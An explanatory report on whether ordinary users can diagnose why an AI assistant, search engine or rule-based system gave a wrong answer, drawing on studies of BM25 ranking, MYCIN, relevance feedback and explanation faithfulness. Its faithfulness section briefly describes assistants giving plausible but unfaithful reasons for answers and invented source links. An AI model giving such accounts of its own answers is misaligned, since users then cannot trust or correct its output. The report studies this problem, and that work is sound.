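# Whether users can diagnose why an AI assistant gave a wrong answer

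## What does it take to work out why an answer was wrong?

*Error legibility* is how far a user can work out the cause of a wrong answer from what the system shows her. It varies a good deal between systems. A search engine shows a list of pages, and a rule-based program can show the rule it applied. An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces answers one small piece at a time, may show only the answer. Many assistants now also cite sources, display the model's reasoning, or give an account of their own error when asked. These aids matter most to ordinary users, meaning people with no access to the system's code, its logs or its weights (the numbers a model learned in training). Developers and other experts can see more, so if they can't diagnose an error, ordinary users probably can't either.

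### Noticing, finding, understanding, fixing

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's help system how long she has to return headphones she bought in a sale. The system answers 30 days, but the correct answer is 14. The shop's general returns page allows 30 days for most goods, and a separate page of sale terms reduces this to 14 for anything discounted.

*Detection* is noticing that the answer is wrong. If the shop refused a sale return from the customer's sister on day 20, the customer has good reason to doubt the 30-day figure but does not know where it came from. *Localisation* is finding the step, rule, source or input where the mistake entered. If the answer includes a link, she can follow it to the general returns page and see the 30 days there. She still cannot tell whether the system never had the sale terms, had them but failed to find them, or found them but did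 not use them. *Diagnosis* is telling these cases apart, and so knowing which change would have produced the right answer.

*Repair* means getting the right answer now or stopping the mistake from recurring. Diagnosis does not guarantee repair. An employee might tell the customer that nobody ever loaded the sale terms into the system, but the customer can't load them herself. Repair can also happen without diagnosis. The customer might reword her question and get the right answer, 14, but never learn what made the difference.

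Experts also get stuck between these stages. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs by teams of LLM agents, in which several LLMs take turns to act on a task, for instance by browsing the web. Three experts on such agents, who knew that every run had failed, spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and the step responsible, or about 27 minutes per log. They marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their own annotations as uncertain. An exchange about headphones is far shorter than these logs, so it should take less time to diagnose, but the customer has no log to work from, whereas the annotators had full ones.

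### What counts as the cause

The idea of cause at work here is a change that would have yielded the right answer. Zhang and colleagues give a formal version. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a failed run, replace the mistaken action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, adjust the later steps to match, and call the new record τ′. The mistake was decisive if

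Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

When several mistakes pass the test, they treat the earliest as the cause. The test rules out mistakes that made no difference. For example, if the shop's answer also misspelt the brand of the headphones, correcting the spelling would not change the 30 days.

A wrong answer can have more than one cause. Adding the word "sale" to the customer's question might have produced the 14-day answer, and so might adding a line about discounts to the general returns page. Which omission counts as the cause depends partly on who is asking, since the customer can change her question but only the shop can change its pages. Testing one change at a time can also miss a cause. If two pages give the 30-day figure, correcting only one of them may not change the answer.

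The step where a run first went wrong is also not always the step whose correction would have saved it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed agent runs, distinguishes the two and allows the first to come earlier than the second. A user who has localised a mistake, in the sense used above, has found where it entered but may still not know what change would have rescued the answer, which diagnosis requires.

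Correcting one answer is also different from correcting the system. If the customer adds "sale" to her question and gets 14, the next customer who leaves the word out will still get 30. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose email program learns to sort her messages into folders. Alice can correct the placement of a message about hockey from her colleague Bob by moving it to "sports", but she has to hope that the program learns from the topic and not the sender. To correct the program itself, she needs a way to mark hockey as the reason, which the paper's prototype, EluciDebug, gave its users.

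### Four systems that could have answered

In **keyword search**, the customer types a few words. The program looks them up in an index, a table built in advance that lists the pages containing each word. It collects the matching pages and ranks them by a score, which typically rises when a page uses the words often and when few other pages use them. The customer sees a list of titles with short extracts. She opens the general returns page, reads the figure of 30 days and draws the conclusion herself, so the system never gives "30 days" as an answer.

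A **rule-based system** reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules that people wrote. One of the shop's rules might be that if the item is electronic and the customer has a receipt, then the return period is 30 days. The program takes in facts such as the type of item and the date of purchase, usually through a form or a menu, and compares them with the "if" part of each rule. When a rule matches, the program adds the "then" part to its facts, which may let further rules match. The user sees the conclusion and, in some systems, the chain of rules that led to it.

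**Retrieval-augmented generation** (RAG) joins a search to an LLM. When a customer types a question, a retrieval program searches a collection of documents, which the operator has usually cut into passages, and picks the few passages that match best. It often converts the question and the passages into long lists of numbers and compares those, so a passage can match without sharing a word with the question. The software then gives the LLM the chosen passages, the question and the *system prompt*, which contains the provider's instructions and which users do not normally see. The LLM writes an answer, and the customer gets a sentence or two, often with links, but usually can't see what the search left out.

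An **end-to-end LLM** answers from its training alone. It receives the system prompt and the question, with no documents. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats until the answer is complete. It produces "30 days" because training made those words likely after such a question, so the customer has no source page to open. She sees the answer and, with some models, a *reasoning trace* (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer) or a summary of it.

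Many assistants switch between these last two designs from one question to the next, so the customer may not know which one she just used.

### Mental models and the gulf of evaluation

How she interprets the 30 days will depend on her *mental model*, her working idea of how the system behaves, which she uses to predict and control it. Even a shallow model can be useful. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes a novice who believes that a computer remembers typed text only after the user presses "save", and who can therefore predict that switching it off too early will lose work. The paper distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a thing, from structural ones, which cover how and why it works. "Add more words if the answer looks off" is functional, and it may be enough to repair an answer. To diagnose the headphones answer, the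 customer needs some structural knowledge, namely that the system searches a particular collection and that a separate program writes the reply.

People who use AI assistants regularly tend to understand how they work in outline but not in detail. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, interviewed 16 such users and watched each of them work through four search tasks on RAG prototypes. Many could describe in general terms a model trained on a great deal of text, but few could use that knowledge to explain an individual answer. One participant said that the system calculates how likely the next word is and also looks things up in a database. When the prototypes listed their sources, participants liked the links and followed them, but most did not conclude that the system had just run a web search. Some had met invented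 links before and were unsure what these ones were for. The participants were highly educated and rated their own technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10, so a wider public would probably do no better.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman calls the gap between what a system did and what its user can tell of it the *gulf of evaluation*. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) pairs it with the gulf of execution, the gap between the user's goals and the commands the system accepts. Designers narrow the gulf of execution by making the commands fit the user's goals, and the gulf of evaluation by making the display present a good model of the system that the user can easily perceive and interpret. Chat assistants have done much more to narrow the gulf of execution. Users can type a question as it occurs to them, but they then have to judge the answer without seeing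 how the system produced it. The 1985 paper identified this trade-off in conversational interfaces, where language stands between the user and a hidden world, and the user deals with descriptions of things instead of the things themselves.

### When an explanation is true to the system

A good explanation can help a user work out why an answer was wrong. In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues borrowed two tests for explanations from formal logic. *Soundness* ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system. Explaining a complicated model as if it were a simple one makes the explanation less sound. *Completeness* ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation covers all of that system. For a single answer, a complete explanation includes everything that mattered, so giving only some of the model's reasons makes it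 less complete.

Suppose the help system adds, "This is the period on our general returns page." If it did take the figure from there, the explanation is true. But if the system never searched the sale terms, the explanation leaves that out, and the customer needs to know it to work out why the answer was wrong.

Users are poor judges of how sound or complete an explanation is. The study gave 17 people without a computing background song recommendations, with explanations on paper that varied in soundness and completeness. Those whose explanations were high on both earned three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender. When participants rated the two qualities separately, they barely distinguished between them, with ratings that differed by an average of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not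 have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a sheet listing everything it did use. With four or five people to a group, the scores are only suggestive, but chance is a less likely explanation for a mistake that all 17 made.

Research on language models relies more on a third idea, faithfulness. An explanation, a citation or a reasoning trace is *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A system can produce one without the other. In one of their examples, a text generator learns from explanations written by humans and then writes similar ones for another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right, but they aren't based on how the model made those decisions. Similarly, an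 assistant might write that the customer has 30 days "because headphones count as electronics", a sensible reason that may have played no part in the answer.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong answer can also come with a faithful explanation. This is the best case for diagnosis because the explanation then leads to the fault.

Nobody can read a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test the faithfulness of its explanations indirectly. In a *removal test*, they take out the source or step that supposedly mattered and rerun the model. If the answer stays the same, the explanation is in doubt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Someone who reads "because headphones count as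 electronics" would expect a different answer for a coat. If the model also answers 30 days for the coat, the explanation was misleading.

Both tests are fallible. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers to the same input, that a stray comma can change the output, and that a model may ignore the input text and answer from its training. Models have continued to label the sentiment of a passage after researchers deleted every word that expressed sentiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats how to validate measures of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated this difficulty, arguing that every explanation simplifies and so none will meet a strict standard. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

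### How studies measure success

Detection is the easiest of the four achievements to measure. Researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of the wrong ones they accept. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 high-school graduates, using science and maths problems too hard for most of them to check. Participants who saw only the AI's answer accepted 54 per cent of the wrong ones.

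To test localisation, researchers ask participants to point to a step or a source and compare the choice with a reference, which for Zhang and colleagues was the annotators' consensus. To test diagnosis, they have to ask for reasons. In the EluciDebug experiment, Kulesza and colleagues asked participants what the program would predict and why, then graded only the "why", because anyone can guess a prediction. They measured repair separately, as the accuracy the program gained per correction. Counting repair attempts is easier but less informative. Degachi and colleagues classed 25 of their participants' 133 queries as repairs, which shows how often people tried to fix an answer but not how often they succeeded.

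None of this measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would catch more errors, even though the highlighting doesn't show how the system reached any answer. An aid can therefore help people without being faithful, so each property needs its own evidence.

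Many studies measure only how participants feel. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that LLM-written text beside technical charts of a model's behaviour raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. Neither figure measures whether participants could find a mistake. Where researchers have collected both ratings and performance, the two have often not matched. Palod and colleagues showed one group an argument for the AI's answer, which a different model had written afterwards. Participants rated it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached that answer in 83 per cent of cases, the highest score of any explanation in the study. They accepted 58 per cent of the wrong answers, four percentage points more than people who saw no explanation. With 25 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but the best-rated explanation did not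 help participants catch errors.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI, which explained its answers by either listing the main ingredients or showing photographs of similar meals. They trusted the ingredient lists more (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with the lists and 63 per cent with the photographs. In a companion experiment, where people only had to predict the AI's output, people preferred the photographs. The ability to predict an AI's output is therefore an uncertain guide to whether people will catch its errors when making their own decisions.

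Satisfaction is also a flawed measure, because a customer who never learns that 30 days was wrong has no reason to complain. In the music study, people who understood the recommender better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its songs. Degachi and colleagues found that average satisfaction fell from 5.0 out of 7 when the interface showed only an answer to 4.3 when it also showed sources, search terms and a check against the sources. All participants used the interfaces in the same order, so fatigue may explain some of the drop. The researchers suggest that the added information made people more aware of the system's limits and errors.

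## Can users tell why a keyword search failed?

Keyword search seems the easiest of the four systems to diagnose, because the customer gets the 30-day figure from a page she opened herself. But she may not know why the page with the right figure was missing from the search results, or ranked so low that she never saw it.

### From words to a list of pages

Many indexes record each word's position on a page, as well as which pages contain it, so that the engine can rank pages higher when the query's words are close together.

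Suppose the customer types "returns on sale". Many engines alter such a query before searching. They drop *stopwords*, common words such as "on" that occur on nearly every page and so do little to distinguish pages. They also match words that differ only in their endings, so "returns" also finds "return" and "returned". This practice, called *stemming*, can go wrong. Hearst (2009), in *Query Specification*, gives the example of "building", which an engine may treat as a form of the verb "build".

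That leaves "return" and "sale", each with its list of pages. The simplest engines keep only the pages that appear on both lists. A user can apply this rule of *exact matching* herself. If a page she expected is missing, it must lack one of her words. A 2008 post on the search blog The Noisy Channel sums up the appeal as "what you ask is what you get".

Exact matching often finds nothing. Shneiderman (1997) reported that at some services 30 per cent of searches returned no results. Early web engines avoided this by accepting pages that contained only some of the words and ranking them by a score, but according to Hearst, searchers could not understand why a page at the top might contain only one of their three words. Web engines then went back to requiring every word. This rule was easier to understand, and the web had grown so large that almost any two or three words occurred together somewhere.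 A shop's help site is much smaller, so its designers still have to choose between empty lists and partial matches.

### What goes into a score

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is one of the standard ways to score pages. For a page D and a query Q, it adds up a number of points for each query word q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl))

IDF(q) = ln((N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5))

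f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs on the page, |D| is the page's length in words, and avgdl is the average page length in the collection. The collection has N pages, of which n(q) contain the word, and IDF (inverse document frequency) uses these counts to give rare words more weight. The engine's designers choose k₁ (commonly 1.2), which limits how much repetition can add to the score, and b (commonly 0.75), which sets how much a page's length counts against it.

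Say the shop's help site has 200 pages with an average length of 100 words. "Return" occurs on 40 of them and "sale" on 10, which gives IDF values of 1.377 and 2.898. The general returns page is 100 words long. It uses "return" four times and "sale" once, in the phrase "proof of sale". The page with the 14-day rule is 50 words long and has the title "Clearance terms". It uses "return" twice and "sale" not at all, so its whole score comes from one word:

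1.377 × (2 × 2.2) / (2 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5)) = 1.377 × 4.4 / 2.75 = 2.20

| | General returns page | Clearance terms |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 100 | 50 |
| Uses of "return" | 4 | 2 |
| Uses of "sale" | 1 | 0 |
| Points for "return" | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Points for "sale" | 2.90 | 0 |
| Score | 5.23 | 2.20 |

The wrong page wins easily, and more than half of its score comes from "proof of sale", which has nothing to do with discounts.

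Even with two search words and a few pages, the order is hard to predict. The general page uses "return" twice as often as the clearance page but scores only 0.13 more for that word, because each repetition adds less than the last and the clearance page gets a higher score for being short. A 100-word advertisement for the summer sale that uses "sale" once and never mentions returns would score 2.90 and rank above the clearance page.

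Suppose the shop adds 100 product pages of average length, all containing "sale" and none containing "return". "Sale" is no longer a rare word, so the advertisement's score drops to 0.54. The score for the clearance terms rises to 2.98, and the two pages swap places, although neither the pages nor the query has changed. The customer could not work this out from the results, because the cause lies in 100 pages she has never looked at. Under exact matching, she can explain a missing page by checking it for her words, but to explain why one page outranks another under BM25, she needs word counts and lengths for both, figures for the whole collection, and the formula's settings.

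### "Sale" and "clearance"

She may still be able to fix her search. With the original 200 pages, her results list the general returns page first, then the advertisement, then "Clearance terms". The extracts under the titles usually show the query's words in bold. The first extract has "sale" in bold, but as part of "proof of sale". The third has "return" in bold but no "sale", and its title suggests that the shop calls discounted goods "clearance". She tries "clearance returns". If "clearance" occurs on five of the site's pages, and twice on "Clearance terms", that page's score rises to 7.92 and the general page's score falls to 2.33. She opens the new top result and finds the answer, 14 days.

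That is a full diagnosis, since she knows which change produced the right answer, and she made it from the titles and bold words alone, without any knowledge of BM25. An exact-matching engine follows a simpler rule, but it would have made this error harder to repair because it would have left the clearance page out of the results entirely. She could have reasoned that the right page must lack one of her words, but she would have had to get "clearance" from somewhere else, perhaps her receipt, or drop "sale" and look through all 40 pages about returns.

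All of this assumes that she looks past the first result, which gives a plain answer to her question. The Noisy Channel observes that users satisfied with a top result are unlikely to wonder how the engine chose it.

It also assumes that she will think of a different word, and people often don't. According to Hearst's *Query Reformulation* (2009), about half of search sessions involve some rewording. But in Anick's 2003 study of the web engine AltaVista, which Hearst summarises, only 12 per cent of the rewordings expressed the same idea in other words, as when "job listings" became "job openings". People more often added or changed a modifier (25 per cent) or added detail (24 per cent).

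Hearst also describes searchers who get stuck on their first wording, which psychologists call anchoring. One person who wanted to know how many people had bought the latest Harry Potter book typed eight queries in a row, all containing the book's full title and the word "sales". The searcher did little more than add, remove or move words such as "amount", "quantity" and "actual". A customer who did the same would go from "returns on sale" to "sale returns policy" and "returns for sale items", and an exact-matching engine would miss the clearance terms each time.

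### Changes to the query that users don't see

The customer's problem was with vocabulary, which was at least visible on the screen. Users can't see a search engine remove stopwords or stem words. In 2001, Muramatsu and Pratt tested whether people could explain the effects of these steps, in an experiment that Hearst describes in detail. Fourteen participants ran set queries on pairs of search engines that handled the query differently. They said beforehand what they expected to find and afterwards tried to explain the results.

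The query "To be or not to be" consists entirely of stopwords. Ten of the 14 participants expected results about Shakespeare or *Hamlet*, but one engine dropped every word and returned nothing. Nine participants could not give an explanation that resembled stopword removal. Three assumed that the engine's collection was different or contained no literature, a belief that gives users no reason to reword the query.

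Participants found stemming no easier. For the query "run", one engine also matched "running" and "runner" and the other did not, but only three people connected the difference with word endings. When they compared "fire boat" with "boat fire", nine had not expected word order to matter, and only five gave an even vaguely accurate explanation.

Participants did better with the rule that every word must match. The query "scuba snorkel arooba", with Aruba misspelt on purpose, returned nothing on an engine that required all three words and many results on one that accepted any of them. Six people came close to describing the difference, though three of them needed to see the two lists side by side. Three more could explain why the first engine returned nothing, but not why the second returned so many results.

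The researchers picked queries that exaggerated these effects, so everyday searches should go wrong less often. But participants could compare results from different engines, an advantage ordinary users don't have. The study was also small, with fourteen participants, and used search engines from 2001. It is still the most direct evidence here on diagnosis because the researchers asked participants for causes as well as ratings.

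Shneiderman had already described a worse case, in which an engine treats "and" and "not" as stopwords. It Turns "bees and not honey" into "bees honey", and so returns more pages about honey than a search for "bees" alone. On this account, the only real solution was to tell users how the engine had interpreted their query, which would be very hard to explain clearly to people without technical knowledge.

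### Showing the query and letting people edit it

Koenemann and Belkin tried something close to this in 1996, with 64 novices and 75,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles. *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (Koenemann, 1996) describes the design. The search engine offered *relevance feedback*, in which a user marks some articles as relevant and the engine adds words from them to the query. One group searched without it. For a second group the engine added words without showing them, a third group could see the added words, and a fourth could see and edit them.

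*Studies of User Interaction with Relevance Feedback Systems* (1999), part of a textbook on information retrieval, gives the statistical results. People who could edit the words got a significantly higher share of relevant articles near the top of their results than people with no feedback. The groups with hidden and visible words scored in between. The experiment therefore supports editable feedback over no feedback, but it does not establish that editing the words works better than only seeing them.

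Search times did not differ significantly, but the number of rounds people needed did. People averaged 5.8 rounds when they could edit the added words, 7.7 when the words were hidden, 8.2 without feedback, and 8.8 when they could see the words but not change them. Seeing the words did not by itself lower the average. Perhaps people who noticed an unhelpful word kept searching for a way around it, since they could see part of the cause but could not fix it directly.

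Vakkari, Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Query exhaustivity, relevance feedback and search success*, ran a similar comparison with 26 students, half of whom could delete words from the engine's list of 15. They conclude that letting students delete words led to better searches than fully automatic expansion, but the early rounds only weakly support this. In the first round with added words, students who could delete words found 2.1 relevant documents on average and the others found 1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The students who could delete words had also done slightly better in the initial search, before there was anything to delete. The best predictor of success was how many aspects of the topic the query covered. For a question about diet and osteoporosis in old age, that meant including words for the disease, the nutrients, bone density and elderly people.

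Few people ever got to use relevance feedback. Hearst reports that it remained very rare in search engines, probably because judging a series of pages takes more effort than typing another query. Spelling suggestions take much less effort, and they show the user what went wrong by identifying the misspelt word and offering a correction. Yet in a 2006 study by Hargittai, none of the 37 people who made a mistake while using Google clicked on the suggested spelling. But in Russell's figures, also from 2006, a third of the people who reworded a two-word query used the spelling correction.

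### What people believe about ranking

Beginners may not suspect that their query is the problem. Hearst cites a 1997 study by Pollock and Hockley in which novices did not know that searching usually takes several attempts. When their first attempt failed, they concluded that they were no good at searching or that the system did not have what they wanted. An expert in another study chose words by picturing "how I could imagine someone wording a site that contains that information". The same structural knowledge, that the engine compares the query with the shop's own wording, would lead the customer to replace "sale" with "clearance".

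Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and interviewed 11 for *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations*. Participants understood that a page's wording, its popularity and the searcher's own profile could affect the results. They showed little understanding of how recency affects results or how engines vary the results on a page, and some of their ideas about payment for ranking were wrong. Someone who thinks companies buy their places in the ordinary results could easily blame payment for a missing page when the real cause was wording. Even a correct list of ranking factors does not show which of them pushed a particular page down.

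Participants were familiar with the ranking concepts that results pages already explained through "ad" labels and highlighted keywords. The researchers take this as a sign that more labels might help. That is a reasonable guess, but search engines may have labelled the concepts people found easiest to understand.

Ramos and Eickhoff (*Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*, 2020) tested a much fuller explanation. They asked online workers to research the structural problems of high-speed aircraft in a collection of aerospace articles, with 50 people using each of three interfaces. The first showed titles, the second added abstracts, and the third also added coloured bars showing how much each query word contributed to a result's BM25 score. The bars are a faithful explanation in the strict sense, because the score is the sum of the contributions they show.

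People who saw the bars agreed much more strongly that it was clear why one result ranked above another. They also finished sooner, in 67.6 seconds on average, against 70.7 with abstracts and 85.9 with titles alone. But they did no better on a quiz about what they had found. The quiz was a crude measure, since people could take it up to four times and the researchers excluded anyone who failed all four. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to explain a ranking or fix a failed search, so although people felt they understood the ranking, the study doesn't show whether they could diagnose an error in it.

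People who saw the bars agreed more than people who saw only abstracts that the order of the results matched how trustworthy they were, though the bars group did not differ significantly from the titles-only group. This should worry designers because BM25 counts words, so an article full of errors can score as highly as a sound one. The bars explained the score accurately, but they seem to have encouraged some people to treat it as a measure of trustworthiness.

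### Was search ever transparent?

The evidence only partly supports search's reputation for transparency. *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2022) criticizes researchers' tendency to sort search systems into "explainable" and "black box", often on anecdotal evidence. In the studies above, ordinary users could explain some empty result lists but very few changes to their queries, and none of the studies tested whether users could explain a particular ranking.

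In 1997, long before language models began answering questions, Shneiderman called search ranking a mystery to many users and sometimes a trade secret. Search engines now rely on models trained on millions of user interactions, and Ramos and Eickhoff say that even technically minded people struggle to tell what decides the order of results. Coloured bars can explain a BM25 score because it is a simple sum, but a trained model may have no such sum to display.

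Hearst quotes a Google engineer who summarized the trend in search engines as a move from "Give me what I typed" to "Give me what I want". The second kind of engine might treat "sale" and "clearance" as synonyms and take the customer straight to the right page. Most people would prefer that, and Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) want engines to give good, consistent results however a searcher phrases a question (*Where Do Queries Come From?*). But when such an engine gets it wrong, the user has a harder time finding out why. Changing a word and watching the results is the one experiment that any user can run, and it becomes less informative as the results depend less on the words.

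The results list can help users notice a problem because it shows each answer with its source and keeps conflicting answers in view. The general returns page and the clearance terms appear in the same list, so a customer who opens both will find 30 days on one and 14 on the other, and will see that they conflict. An assistant that retrieved the same two pages could give her a single sentence that mentions only the 30 days. But the list helps only people who read down it, and Ramos and Eickhoff note that searchers prefer results near the top even when those are less relevant, so clearance terms in third place might well go unread.

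## Can users find and fix a faulty rule?

With keyword search, the customer read a page and drew her own conclusion. A rule-based system draws the conclusion for her, but it can also print the rule it used, so she may be able to spot a mistake in the rule by reading it. The best-known early attempt at this was a 1970s medical program for doctors. Ordinary people now write if-then rules for their homes, and researchers have measured how well they find and fix faulty ones.

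### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on antibiotic treatment. It asked questions about a patient, identified the organisms that were probably causing the infection, and recommended drugs. It used rules that its developers had collected from medical experts. Under one rule, if an organism is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, the degree of confidence the program should assign to the conclusion if the rule's conditions are definitely true.

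MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could conclude an identity. If one of those rules depended on the organism's category, finding the category became a new goal, and MYCIN looked up the rules for that. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it prompted the doctor for it.

A doctor using MYCIN could reply to any of its questions by typing WHY. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It prints Rule 37 and separates the conditions it has already established (the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) from the one still open. If the infection did not come from the hospital,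 the rule gives 0.8 evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows that it needs the category because Rule 3 uses it to identify the organism.

HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its source. When the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism could live with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks how it got the result of the Gram stain, it replies, "You said so", and gives the number of the question. That reply helps with diagnosis because a user who typed a wrong fact can correct it without changing the rules.

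MYCIN could answer these questions because it recorded each goal, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. For a rule that failed, it also recorded the condition responsible. The explanations were faithful because they came from this log of what the program had done. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, traces WHY to a programmers' debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English version would be useful to doctors.

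### How an expert found a missing rule

Randall Davis, who developed WHY and HOW, used the same record to help experts correct MYCIN. His program, TEIRESIAS, led an expert back through a consultation to the point where it went wrong. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a complete session.

MYCIN has concluded that a patient's blood infection probably comes from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert thinks the list should leave out *Pseudomonas* and add *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the error and begins with *Pseudomonas*.

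That conclusion came from Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* when an organism's category is unknown and it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. The expert replies that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have classified the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS next displays the two rules that might have established this category. Rule 116 failed because it applies only when the Gram stain is unknown, and here MYCIN had the result. Rule 50 failed because it applies only to infections caught in hospital, which this one was not. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither should have succeeded for this patient, so a rule must be missing.

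TEIRESIAS now prompts the expert for a rule that would put this patient's organism in the Enterobacteriaceae. Davis points out that this is much easier to answer than a general question about what the program ought to know. The expert types two conditions in English and corrects TEIRESIAS when it misreads them as four. TEIRESIAS also compares the new rule with existing ones and suggests a third condition, about how the organism entered the body. Under the resulting Rule 383, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae if the patient has this type of blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism entered through the digestive tract.

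Finally, TEIRESIAS reruns the case. MYCIN can now establish the category, so Rule 184 fails and *Pseudomonas* disappears from the list. Another rule, which had failed without the category, now succeeds and adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. One new rule has corrected all three errors, and the right answer confirms the diagnosis of what went wrong.

The record of failed rules made this possible. An expert who saw only the rule that produced *Pseudomonas* might have changed Rule 184, which was correct, and caused errors for other patients.

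The session was a favourable demonstration, though. Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule, which he chose because restoring it would show many of the program's abilities. The user already knew the right answer and enough bacteriology to judge each rule. TEIRESIAS addresses the user as "Dr. Davis", so the session doesn't show how an independent physician would have done.

TEIRESIAS also relied on the assumption that MYCIN's *inference engine*, the part that applies the rules, worked correctly. An expert could report that every step looked right even though the conclusion was wrong, but TEIRESIAS offered this choice only as a last resort. The rerun covered only one patient, so Rule 383 might still have given wrong results for others.

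### Why does the rule hold?

Even a complete record of the rules may not be enough to judge whether one of them is wrong. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, later built a program to teach medical students from its rules and was surprised by how little the explanations helped. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, traces the problem to what the rules left out. For example, one rule advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules did not include this reason, so MYCIN could show that it had used the rule but could not explain why the rule was true.

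Suppose a seven-year-old has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug likely to work. A doctor who knows that the rule's age limit is there because tetracycline can stain children's teeth may decide that the rule needs an exception. Without knowing the reason, the doctor cannot tell whether ignoring the limit would stain the child's teeth or kill her.

Readers could also easily mistake the purpose of some conditions. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking whether children were alcoholics, because the people who wrote the rule assumed they were not. It had no medical basis, but a student might conclude from it that alcoholism carries no risk of infection before the age of 18. MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions, which often depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules.

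Davis had noticed part of this problem. Project members sometimes came across an old rule that seemed to make little sense, so TEIRESIAS asked experts to record a reason for each new rule. The reason given for Rule 383 is that the system had failed to infer the category, which let Rule 184 go wrong. This explains why MYCIN needed another rule, but not why an organism that enters through the digestive tract is likely to belong to the Enterobacteriaceae. A later expert who doubted the rule would have no medical argument to check.

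Adding the reasons would have been hard because, according to Clancey, physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, and a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemistry. But a user who wants to diagnose an error rarely needs that much detail. Knowing that tetracycline blackens children's teeth would be enough for most doctors to decide whether an exception makes sense.

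### Smart-home rules and their bugs

The rules that people write for their own lights, locks and heating are a better test of what ordinary users can do. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") offer *trigger-action programming*, which uses rules such as "IF it starts raining, THEN close the windows". Some versions add a WHILE part, so that the windows close only while nobody is home. The rules are short and concern familiar things, and the user can read and edit all of them.

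People struggle to understand faulty rules. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) identified ten classes of bug involving control flow, timing and users' mistaken expectations. The researchers then showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, people were worse at predicting what a rule would do when it had the bug. The researchers did not ask anyone to repair a rule, but people who misjudge what a rule will do are unlikely to see what is wrong with it.

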